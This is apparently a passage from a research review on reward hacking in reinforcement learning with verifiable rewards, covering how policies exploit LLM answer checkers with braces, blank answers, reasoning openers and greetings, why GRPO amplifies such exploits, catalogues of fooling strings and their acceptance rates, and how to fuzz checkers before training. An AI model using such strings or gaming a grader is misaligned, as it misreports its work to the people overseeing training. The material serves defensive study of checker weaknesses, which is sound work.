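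Froger and colleagues stopped the exploit by having the language model also check the style of messages, using the same check for every task. In follow-up experiments, they found that this prevented further reward hacking. They don't identify the policy, say when the exploit appeared, or give the share of messages that contained code. They also don't say how long the follow-up runs lasted, which matters because the fine-tuned verifier in the DeepscaleR run held up for 450 steps.

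The paper also reports that the ARE Verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories (records of what an agent did in a task), with a precision of 0.99. The trajectories came from running various models on the benchmark. The verifier is therefore accurate on ordinary attempts, as were several checkers that accept empty answers.

### Greetings that satisfied a step-by-step grader

The checkers in all these runs had a reference answer to compare with. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a similar failure in a process reward model, which had no reference answer. This kind of model reads a solution step by step and scores how sound each step looks. It is appealing because it can grade work on problems with no recorded answer and gives the policy feedback on which step went wrong.

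Cheng and colleagues made a process reward model by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter math model on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They then trained three small Qwen2.5 models as policies on about 8,000 math problems.

They mainly studied how to turn several step scores into a training signal. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose a response has two steps of preliminary thinking that score 0.8 and 0.7, then an incorrect calculation that scores −0.6. The sums are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.6, so training makes the thinking more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the response failed. With this method, training collapsed at training step 25, and policies learned to produce preliminary thinking without solving the problem.

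The researchers replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to the worst one receives the lowest score still to come, so all three steps in the example receive −0.6 and become less likely. This change delayed the trouble considerably. The larger of the two mathematical policies raised its average on five benchmarks from 39.5 to 49.3, about the same as a policy trained on rule-based verdicts.

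Reward hacking still began at step 270. The process reward model's scores continued to rise, but the rule-based verdicts, which the researchers recorded but did not use for training, then became sharply worse. The policy had learned to give irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", and sometimes empty ones.

Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step helps explain why a greeting can get a higher reward than an attempted solution. A ten-step solution can contain ten mistakes, and one is enough to give the whole response a low value. A greeting makes no claim, so it can't be wrong. If it scores 0.5, the whole response gets 0.5, which is higher than any attempt with a bad step. Cheng and colleagues add that their process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores the greeting with no information that the response is about to end.

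These greetings are a borderline case under this report's definition. They contain no candidate answer, and the policy learned them from reward, but a process reward model isn't an answer checker, because it doesn't compare an answer with a reference or return a verdict of accept or reject. The case still shows that empty outputs can earn reward in more than one way. The verifier could complete the brace from the reference answer in its prompt, but "Happy Birthday." earned its reward without a reference answer.

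This failure is also the most consistent of those described here. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that relied on the process reward model alone, and they regard it as inevitable with reward models of this design. By comparison, Huang and colleagues' policy exploited one model-based checker out of the four they tried.

Adding a small number of rule-based verdicts largely solved the problem. The researchers attached reference answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems and gave an extra reward for answering those correctly. An irrelevant greeting never earns that extra reward. Training was then as stable as with rule-based verdicts alone, and the same policy's average score rose to 53.3.

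Training was sensitive to the balance between the two rewards. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process scores and trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the run collapsed at step 365. Up to step 360, none of the responses that the rules marked correct had been highly repetitive or long enough to hit the length limit. Some were at step 361, four steps before the reward and accuracy fell sharply. The policy had presumably given the right answer somewhere in these responses, because the rules accepted them after extracting an answer that matched the reference.

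Cheng and colleagues tried to repair this run by giving no reward to any response that scored above a threshold on a formula for repetition. This made little difference, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the formula couldn't detect. The style check in Gaia2 worked better, at least in its developers' experiments. It used a language model to judge the whole message, which is harder to evade than a fixed formula, but the same kind of model had accepted the code originally.

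## How a rare wrong acceptance comes to dominate training

When a brace first earns a reward, it may account for one output in several thousand and have no visible effect on the average reward. GRPO can still make it the policy's usual answer, because on a question the policy cannot solve, an accepted brace gets a higher reward than every other output in its group.

### One accepted brace among eight outputs

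Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at such a question. Seven are wrong, and the checker rejects them. The eighth is a brace, which the checker accepts. The average reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The advantages are:

- the brace: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65
- each of the other seven outputs: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38

The brace gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. On a question where the checker accepts five of eight attempts, each correct answer gets only +0.77. The update therefore pushes more than three times as hard toward the brace as toward each of those correct answers.

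Training does not penalize a rejected brace on a question like this. If the checker had rejected the brace too, all eight rewards would have been 0, and so would all eight advantages. On an easy question where the other seven outputs are correct, a rejected brace gets an advantage of −2.65, and an accepted one gets 0 because all eight rewards are equal.

The runs by Huang and colleagues used batches of 8,192 outputs. If one output in 1,000 is a brace and the checker accepts 30% of braces, a batch of that size contains about eight braces, and on average about 2.5 of them earn a reward. That is 0.03% of the outputs, far too few to show in the average reward.

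### When the exploit grows

Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a brace on a given question, m the average reward of the policy's other outputs on that question, and p the share of its outputs that are braces. The average reward over all outputs is pa + (1 − p)m. A brace exceeds that average by

a − [pa + (1 − p)m] = (1 − p)(a − m)

The exploit's average advantage is positive exactly when a is greater than m, so the exploit grows on a question if the checker accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but not the sign of its average.

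The table applies this to a brace with a 30% acceptance rate, in a group with seven other outputs.

| Average reward of the other outputs | Average advantage of the brace |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.79 |
| 0.1 | +0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.37 |
| 0.8 | −1.05 |

The brace gains on hard questions and loses on easy ones. As the policy learns to solve more questions, m rises, and a brace that gained early in training may start to lose. If braces instead replace real attempts and the policy gets worse at solving problems, m falls and the brace starts to gain on questions where it used to lose.

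Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that GRPO behaves much like natural selection, with reward in the role of fitness. For a perfect checker and a single question, they derive an equation equivalent to

dq/dt = η[q(1 − q)]^(3/2)

where q is the probability of a correct answer and η is the learning rate. Only the checker's verdicts enter this equation, so it applies equally to a brace that is the only output the checker accepts on a question.

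According to the equation, if a brace starts at 0.1% of outputs, 63% of the time it takes to reach 90% passes before it reaches 1%. Another 21% passes between 1% and 10%, and the last 16% between 10% and 90%. Growth is slow at first because training can reinforce a brace only after the policy writes one. This could explain why the DeepscaleR run looked healthy for about 450 steps before its reward surged. But the equation treats one question in isolation, and the surge may have come late just because the first accepted brace came late.

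An exploit can spread for a while without making the policy worse. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it starts to do harm. They track the acceptance rate and the hacked share, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 52% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 15%. The reward has gone up, but the share of outputs that are correct has fallen from 45.0% to 44.2%. In general, correctness falls when the growing hacked share removes more correct answers than the rising acceptance adds.

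Moya and colleagues also identify two forces that change the hacked share. Hack bias always raises it, and grows stronger as the share rises because wrong outputs then supply more of the reward. Leakage can raise or lower it. It raises the share when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrong accepted outputs over correct ones. For example, if correct answers tend to be shorter than rejected attempts, a general push toward short outputs could also make the brace more likely.

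The paper's mathematics assumes that the checker never changes, that it accepts every correct answer, and that training moves in infinitely small steps without sampling noise. The paper also reports an experiment with a language model in which reward rose while correctness fell.

### Why one string for many questions spreads faster

A policy uses the same parameters for all questions, so an update that makes a brace more likely on one question usually makes it more likely on others. If the checker accepts a wrong answer such as "17" on only one question, updates from other questions don't reinforce it. Whenever the policy writes "17" on another question and the checker rejects it, the update makes "17" less likely.

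*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. The policy, a network with about 100,000 parameters, answered 64 single-digit multiplication questions by choosing among the 100 two-digit strings. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The experiment varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while the false positive rate on a fixed set of outputs stayed the same.

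Before training, about 12.8% of accepted outputs were wrong, averaged over the questions. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each question had its own wrong answer. When all 64 questions shared the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%, and true accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.4% when the wrong answers differed. The 16.0% averages ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it is not clearly above the starting level.

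The effect was much stronger when the researchers switched to GRPO with groups of eight. The share of accepted outputs that were wrong fell by about 10 percentage points when each question had its own wrong answer, and rose by about 66 points when all questions shared one. The share switched from falling to rising when about 27% of the questions shared the wrong answer.

A control experiment shows that the shared parameters were responsible. Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, with the same starting point and number of training steps. The number of questions sharing a wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even with the universal wrong answer, the copies were still 95.9% accurate.

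Li and colleagues derive an approximate growth condition for the shared network. It uses the share of the string's occurrences that fall on questions where the checker accepts it, giving more weight to questions that influence one another strongly. The string tends to become more common if this share exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. This is the condition a > m applied across questions, and it is the more useful version for a checker that accepts a brace on 30% of questions and always rejects it on the rest.

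A universal weakness therefore isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, the starting policy wrote the shared string about equally often on every question, and training suppressed it unless the checker accepted it on all of them. The policy had learned to solve most questions, so the string needed a high acceptance rate to spread. By the same reasoning, a brace that works on 30% of questions should become rarer if the policy writes it everywhere and solves most of the set. It can still spread if the policy solves fewer than 30%, or learns to write it mainly where it works. "Thought process:" worked on most questions in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so it could exceed the policy's solve rate much more easily.

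Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to the checker that removed equal numbers of wrong acceptances, and so would look the same in an audit that only counted errors. Removing a universal wrong answer led to a final accuracy of 98.7%, while removing separate wrong answers led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38.

These results show a mechanism, but the numbers don't apply to a large model. The researchers planted the wrong answers in the policy's earlier training, and the sign of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates under one optimizer, training amplified even a wrong answer that worked on only one question.

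### Real errors that did not spread

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests the effect of errors that nobody planted. Test suites for programming tasks sometimes accept a wrong program because they miss the inputs on which it fails. Such an error recurs whenever the policy writes that program, but the program is normally useless for other tasks.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 additional tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds, the 400 steps of GRPO in groups of eight, and the absence of a KL penalty.

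The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions finished 0.20 points apart on new tasks. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set before running the experiment. The share of reward going to programs that failed the stricter tests was already at its long-run level in the first few steps and didn't grow.

Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The rest were disputable cases or faults in the extra tests. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes rather than discovered a new trick.

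This result fits the shared-parameters account, since each wrong program worked on only one task. It doesn't prove that account, because the experiment had no universal exploit for comparison. Under Li and colleagues' theory, the separate errors could also have shrunk, but in Zhang's runs they stayed level.

### What a KL penalty prevents

Zhang and Huang's team both trained without a KL penalty. Such a penalty may stop an exploit that the starting model almost never writes, depending on what else the checker accepts on the same question.

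For a reward r and a penalty coefficient β, the policy that gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies a known formula, which Li and colleagues use as their baseline:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r/β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives output y to question x, and π* is the probability after ideal training. This training multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to the rejected ones.

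Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and writes a brace 0.1% of the time, and the checker accepts both. Correct answers outnumber braces by 200 to 1 before training. In this ideal case, the penalty keeps that ratio the same after training, so the brace does not overtake the correct answer.

On a question that the starting model never solves, the brace may be the only output that the checker accepts. Its share of outputs then depends heavily on β:

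| Penalty coefficient β | Share of braces after ideal training, from a start of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% |

Zhao and colleagues' run, with a coefficient of 0.01, collapsed onto reasoning openers. (They normalized their rewards, so the comparison with the table is only approximate.)

A coefficient of 0.3 would keep the brace rare, but it would limit a rare correct answer in the same way. A correct solution that the starting model finds once in 1,000 attempts would also stop at 2.7%. When Li and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.3 in their setting with separate wrong answers, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training without the penalty had been suppressing those wrong answers, and the penalty removed that benefit.

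Moya and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without losing correct answers. The proof compares two worlds in which the checker gives the same verdicts but the correct and wrong accepted outputs are swapped. Training runs identically in both, so any update that reduces wrong acceptances in one world reduces correct answers in the other. Such a guarantee therefore requires additional information about which accepted answers are correct.

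### Does RLVR tolerate checker errors or amplify them?

Researchers disagree about how much a faulty checker matters. Some conclude that RLVR works well despite checker errors, and others that the model learns to exploit them. Much of the disagreement arises because they study different kinds of error.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a checker's errors random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. Errors are systematic if they depend on something else about the question or output, for example if the checker accepts anything containing a certain word.

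Suppose a checker accepts 30% of wrong outputs at random. On a question the policy cannot solve, a brace has the same 30% chance of acceptance as every other wrong output, so a equals m in the growth condition and training does not make the brace more common. On a question the policy can solve, correct answers still become more common as long as the checker accepts them more than 30% of the time.

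Rad and colleagues express this with Youden's index, J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. In their model, the policy learns if J is positive and deteriorates if J is negative. When J is positive, random errors affect how long learning takes but not its final result. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the same change between learning and deterioration at J = 0. But a real run has a limited number of steps, so slower learning can still produce a worse final policy.

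J is little help against a rare exploit because it is an average. If 0.1% of outputs are braces and the checker accepts 30% of those, they add only 0.0003 to the share of outputs that are wrongly accepted. A checker could have a J of 0.85 and still reward the string that later dominates training.

There is fairly good but limited evidence that training tolerates random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flipped unit-test verdicts at random and recorded the best score in each run. With 5% of correct programs rejected, raising the false positive rate from 5% to 50% lowered the best score only from 0.892 to 0.878. But the best score was still 0.781 with both error rates at 50%, which makes the verdicts uninformative, so the score had little room to fall. Nearly all the settings also had only a single run.

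Tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors in the same setting. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker whose errors they controlled. With an accurate checker, both models' average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Moderate random errors mainly slowed learning. When the checker accepted every output containing a chosen word, the result depended on the word.

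When the exploit was "Certainly", the policy learned to start with that word and usually continued with sound arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the policy was trained with an accurate checker. When the exploit was "python", the policy began writing code and making up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The researchers explain the difference by "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that outputs containing the word would have received from an accurate checker. In a larger set of runs with three-word phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. The size of the error was a poor predictor of the damage. In a separate test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more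 damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it made fewer errors at the start.

A third property, which the words "random" and "systematic" leave out, is how many questions a single wrong output works on.

| Work | Errors studied | How far one wrong output works | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Random | No output has an edge | Slower learning while J is positive |
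| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* | Random | No output has an edge | Small losses in most settings |
| Zhang | Systematic, from real test suites | Usually one task | Inflated reward, no growth |
| Egashira and colleagues | Systematic, chosen trigger words | Every question | Often a plateau or collapse |
| Huang and colleagues | Systematic, found by the policy | Many questions | Reward hacking with one of four model-based checkers |

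Single-symbol and gibberish exploits belong with the last two rows, so results on random errors give little reassurance about them. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from their survey, but they note that there is not yet a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to Rad and colleagues' theory of random ones. Moya's and Li's teams fill parts of that gap under simplifying assumptions.

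### Why some runs with a vulnerable checker stay clean

Training can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. In Rad and colleagues' model, an output with zero probability stays at zero. A language model gives nearly every string some small probability, but a string that is rare enough may never appear during a training run.

A 700-step run with 8,192 outputs per step produces about 5.7 million outputs. A string with a probability of one in a million would appear about six times. If the checker accepts it 30% of the time, the policy would be rewarded for it 1.7 times on average, with an 18% chance of never being rewarded. For a string with a probability of one in 100 million, that chance is 98%. Two policies trained against the same flawed checker could therefore have different outcomes because one writes lone symbols slightly more often.

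The policy's strength may therefore matter less than how often the policy happens to write a brace on a question where the checker will accept it. Huang and colleagues had suggested that the policy's strength was the reason their untuned verifier was not exploited.

An exploit that earns rewards may still lose out to correct answers. Rad and colleagues show that when several outputs to a question are equally acceptable, training tends to settle on the one that was most common at the start. If the policy initially gives a correct answer 20% of the time and a brace 0.1% of the time, the correct answer should win, even if the checker always accepts the brace. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did no harm. However, their policies could learn to solve most of the questions. In a training set with many unsolvable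 questions, the brace would have fewer correct answers to compete with.

Gupta and Joshi also report that, in the same arithmetic tasks, a trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited. They attribute this to its low conditional advantage. The growth condition suggests another reason. A policy on its way to 90% accuracy soon gets more reward from honest answers than from a trigger that works half the time.

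Two runs with the same checker can end differently by chance alone. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a policy on mathematical questions ten times, changing only the random seed. Five runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. If half of all runs collapse, a developer who tests such a checker with three runs has a one in eight chance of seeing no collapse.

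## Catalogues of exploit patterns and how often each one works

Giving a checker empty answers and counting how many it accepts is a much quicker way to find exploits than a training run, which takes days and can miss them by chance. Huang et al. and Zhao et al. both did this in 2025, and their lists of probes are the two main catalogues of strings that fool answer checkers. Every probe is wrong by design, so the proportion of times a checker accepts one is its false positive rate for that string.

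Huang and colleagues listed 13 types of string and tried them on 16 checkers, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each of 471 questions from DeepscaleR, they picked one string at random from each type and had the checker compare it with the reference answer.

The ten master keys that Zhao and colleagues tested are fixed strings: four symbols and six reasoning openers in four languages. The researchers submitted each key as the answer to every question in five test sets:

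- Multi-subject RLVR, with 6,000 factual and commonsense questions
- NaturalReasoning, with 5,000 open-domain questions
- GSM8K, with 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems
- MATH, with 5,000 high-school problems
- AIME, with 933 competition problems from 1983 to 2024

That comes to 182,520 verdicts per checker. The researchers tested ten existing checkers this way, including commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which the other catalogue doesn't cover.

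### What the strings contain

The table sorts both catalogues into five families. Each rate is the highest that any checker reached on any string or type in the family, excluding the checkers that Zhao and colleagues retrained to resist such strings.

| Content of the answer | Strings tested | Highest rate, 13-type catalogue | Highest rate, ten master keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lone symbols, a blank space | 44.4% | 95.1% |
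| Noise | Random strings of 1,000 characters | 20.8% | not tested |
| Announcement of a solution | Reasoning openers | not tested | 93.1% |
| Claim that the answer is correct | Nine types | 77.9% | not tested |
| Instruction to the judge | Two types | 41.6% | not tested |

Neither study reports a policy that learned to claim correctness or to instruct the judge. Those two families account for 11 of the 13 types in the first catalogue, so most of that catalogue covers strings that a policy might produce but has not been seen to produce in either study.

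The nine types of claim differ mainly in presentation. Some are a single word of approval or that word repeated many times. Others put the claim inside web-page code or mathematical notation, or imitate the line in which a checker states its verdict. One type adds a sentence of justification. Averaged over the 16 checkers with equal weight, claims with a justification succeeded 21.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a single word of approval.

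Lone symbols, such as a brace, fooled the checkers 12.6% of the time on average, the second-highest rate of the 13 types. Fake system messages averaged 11.8%, direct commands to the judge 7.8%, and gibberish 4.9%. These averages depend on which checkers are in the sample, and three versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family specialized in mathematics, raise them considerably. The 1.5-billion-parameter version accepted 77.9% of the claims with a justification and 44.4% of the symbols.

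Security researchers classify these strings differently. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works selected from 863. It divides attacks into those that corrupt a judge's training and those that manipulate the trained judge, and groups the second kind by technique. The master keys are listed under "token and surface-level perturbations", together with an attack that inserts emojis into harmful text so that a safety judge lets it through. Instructions to the judge are in a separate group, prompt injection.

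This classification suits a developer worried about an outside attacker. Such an attacker can do much more than the hand-written instructions in the 13-type catalogue suggest. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a method that optimizes an injected text against open-source judges and succeeds 89% to 99% of the time. But the method needs access to the judge's internal calculations, which a policy in RLVR doesn't have because it receives only the reward.

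### Acceptance rates in 2025

The next table gives rates for seven checkers. The columns for symbols and gibberish come from the 13-type catalogue. The last two columns give the average and the highest of the 50 master-key rates, one for each of ten keys on each of five test sets. Zhao and colleagues used API versions of GPT-4o and o1 dated January 2025 and a version of Claude 4 Sonnet dated May 2025.

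| Checker | Lone symbols | Gibberish | Master keys, average | Master keys, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 10.6% | – | – |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 18.1% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | – | – | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | – | 12.4% | 57.7% |

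For training, a checker's worst case matters more than its average, because one working string is enough for a policy to exploit it. General-Verifier rejected most of the master keys almost every time, but it accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87.0% of the AIME problems. A developer who saw only its average acceptance rate of 9.7% might have considered it fairly safe.

The string that works most often differs from one checker to another. For both GPT-4o and o1, it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." on GSM8K. For Claude 4 Sonnet, it was a blank space on MATH. A checker that does well on one kind of question may also fail on another. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the blank for 57.7% of the MATH problems but for none of the 6,000 Multi-subject RLVR questions. Its average false-acceptance rate was 4.7% on grade-school arithmetic, against 21.5% for GPT-4o, but 28.2% on AIME, against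 3.6% for GPT-4o.

The language of an opener affects some checkers far more than others. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted the English word "Solution" for 40.1% of questions, the Chinese translation for 25.0%, the Spanish for 1.9% and the Japanese for 0.5%. Qwen2.5-72B accepted all four for at least 77% of questions.

Some published summaries give higher figures for the commercial models than the original paper does. Al Masoud and colleagues write that the master keys reach false positive rates of 80% to 90% on a range of models including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4. In the original results, none of those three exceeded 57.7%, and the rates above 80% came from open models such as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3. In a smaller error, the original paper's text gives GPT-4o a rate of up to 35% for punctuation, with the colon as its example, but its table has 24.4% for the colon and 35.9% for a blank space.

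A checker can judge real answers very well and still accept empty ones. Zhao and colleagues also ran their checkers on VerifyBench, a public set of answers with human labels. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time but accepted 66.8% of the master keys on average. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters was right 92.5% of the time and accepted 80.6% of the keys on average. Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned as a checker, was right 95.0% of the time and accepted only 1.1% of the keys. A developer comparing only the accuracy of these three would have had little reason to choose one over another.

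Both catalogues tested Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted two of 471 lone symbols in one study, while in the other, where the prompt included the question, it accepted a single period as the answer to 78.6% of the MATH problems. An acceptance rate therefore applies to a specific combination of checker, prompt and questions, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure the rate again.

### Strings outside the lists, and newer checkers

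The ten master keys are examples from a much larger group. To look for more, Zhao and colleagues collected about 1.5 million short sentences and words from an encyclopedia, a dictionary and worked solutions to mathematical problems. They used a language model to convert each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the five entries closest to each of the three English openers. They randomly picked two of the five for each opener and tried them on GPT-4o.

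All six new strings worked at least some of the time. "Let's do this step by step." succeeded on 50.0% of the GSM8K questions, nearly as often as the original opener. "mental process", which isn't a natural way to begin a solution, succeeded on 16.1%. Small changes in wording had large effects. On the same questions, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" 36.6% of the time and "The solution" only 7.6%. A developer who blocked only the ten published keys would leave many similar strings unblocked.

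Li, Wu and Liu (2025) showed in *AdvJudge-Zero* that automated search can find accepted strings well beyond the hand-made lists. For comparison, they also tried the original ten master keys on six general-purpose checkers, including models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 families. These came out in late 2024 and 2025, so most are newer than the open models in the original tests.

The newer checkers were still vulnerable. On GSM8K, at least one of the ten keys worked on 92% to 99% of the questions, depending on the checker. On AIME, the share ranged from 33% for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to 87% for Qwen3 with 4 billion. These figures combine all ten keys, so they are higher than the rate for any single key. A policy would have to learn which key works on which question to earn that much reward.

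The retest contradicts the original results for two specialized checkers. In the retest, at least one key worked against Omni-Judge, a checker for mathematical answers, on at most 0.34% of the questions, and against General-Verifier on at most 0.02%. In the original tests, a single key reached success rates of 54.1% against Omni-Judge and 87.0% against General-Verifier. The procedure may explain the difference, because the retest read each verdict from the first word of the checker's output, whereas General-Verifier normally writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither set of figures is a safe basis for choosing one of these checkers.

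All the rates in this section come from models released in 2024 or 2025. The weakness was common across several families of these models, but a developer can't infer from the rates how often a model released in 2026 would accept the same strings.

### The effect of model size

In the results from Huang and colleagues, larger models mostly rejected empty answers more reliably than smaller ones. The table gives average acceptance rates over their 13 types for three families of general-purpose models.

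| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.2% | 12.3% | 23.7% |
| 7 billion | 3.7% | 8.6% | 22.8% |
| 14 billion | 2.2% | 1.6% | – |
| 32 billion | 2.6% | 1.8% | – |
| 72 billion | 1.2% | – | 12.0% |

Specialization had a larger effect than size. At 72 billion parameters, the mathematical model accepted ten times as many probes as the ordinary one, and about twice as many as the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of the discriminative verifier xVerify was the smallest checker and the most resistant, accepting 0.1% of probes.

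Some results behind the averages are also erratic. For claims with a justification, the rates across the five sizes of ordinary Qwen2.5 were 12.5%, 7.6%, 0.0%, 16.6% and 0.0%. The two smallest models weren't near zero in Huang and colleagues' table, although the text describes the 32-billion-parameter model as an exception among sizes that are otherwise near zero. It is safer to conclude that a larger model can be worse on a particular type of string even when it is better on average.

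Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in the same family. They tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on the ten master keys and averaged the acceptance rates. The 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the keys least often. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The average was 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 66.8% for the largest. The pattern was similar on all five test sets.

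The smallest model's low rate has little practical value, because that model judged ordinary answers poorly. The researchers compared each model's verdicts on 2,500 real answers with GPT-4o's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The smallest model scored 0.10, and all the others scored at least 0.81. The 14-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 0.92.

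The researchers therefore recommend mid-sized models as judges. This is reasonable advice for someone who uses Qwen2.5 with a prompt like theirs, but there is little reason to apply it more widely. In the Llama 3 family, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models accepted 76.9% and 80.6% of the keys, so neither would be a good choice. With the prompt that Huang and colleagues used, the largest ordinary Qwen2.5 model was the safest of its family.

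### Probe rates and training results

Acceptance rates poorly predict reward hacking in training. The untuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier accepted more than a fifth of both the lone symbols and the gibberish, yet Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the run that used it, while they saw it in every run with the fine-tuned version.

Of the four model-based checkers that the researchers used in training, the exploited one had the highest acceptance rate for lone symbols and the highest average over the 13 types. But with only four checkers, it would come first one time in four by luck alone. The gap between the two versions was also small, at 139 acceptances against 111 out of 471, so a threshold between those numbers would not be a sensible way to separate safe checkers from unsafe ones.

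A gap this small probably matters less than how often the policy writes a brace, and probing the checker can't measure that frequency.

Probes can also miss a weakness that a policy learns to exploit, as the 13 types missed Qwen2.5-72B's weakness to "Thought process:". Probing is therefore more useful for rejecting a checker than for approving one. Before training, a developer has good reason to repair or replace a checker that accepts a blank space for half of the training questions. But if a checker rejects every probe, that shows only that those particular strings fail with that prompt.

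### How to probe a checker before training

Software engineers have long tested programs by feeding them large numbers of odd or malformed inputs, a technique called fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, June 2026) applies fuzzing to the checkers used in RLVR, to find a checker's false positives before a policy does.

The procedure starts with a few tasks and their correct answers. A program then generates outputs by altering the answers in specific ways, such as giving two contradictory results or omitting the marker for the final answer. The checker under test and a stricter checker both judge every output. An output that the first accepts and the second rejects is an exploit candidate, which the developer inspects. The program saves every verdict so that anyone can recompute the results.

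Ray tested this on rule-based checkers with deliberate faults. One of them marked an arithmetic answer correct if the first number in the output was right. It accepted 83.2% of the wrong outputs, averaged over ten rounds of testing, while the strict version accepted none. Because the fault was planted, these figures don't measure how common such faults are. In a test of real software, the Hugging Face rules accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, all of which stated the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on how strictly a developer wants to enforce the format.

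Finding a fault also took few attempts in these experiments. Templates drawn at random from a fixed pool of outputs exploited the faulty arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four attempts in all of them. A simple learning program that only adjusted how often it chose each template ended with an average reward of 0.97, although only 17% of its outputs were correct. Ray didn't train a language model, and the pool contained many exploits, so a language model in training might need far more attempts.

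Ray tested only programs, but the same procedure works for a checker that is a language model. It is even simpler for empty answers, because they are wrong by definition and the developer needs no second checker to confirm it. Applied to the exploits in this report, it would look like this:

1. **Use the whole reward pipeline.** Each probe should pass through the same extraction program, rules, prompt and sampling settings as in training.
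2. **Test many strings on the training questions.** The two catalogues are a good start. The policy's own shortest outputs are worth adding, because training can reinforce only what the policy writes.
3. **Count each string separately.** An average over ten strings can hide one that nearly always works.
4. **Include correct answers.** A checker that rejects everything passes any test made only of wrong answers.
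5. **Vary the strings that succeed and test again.** In Ray's arithmetic test, the share of exploit candidates rose from 51% to 100% after one round in which the program kept the successful outputs and altered them.

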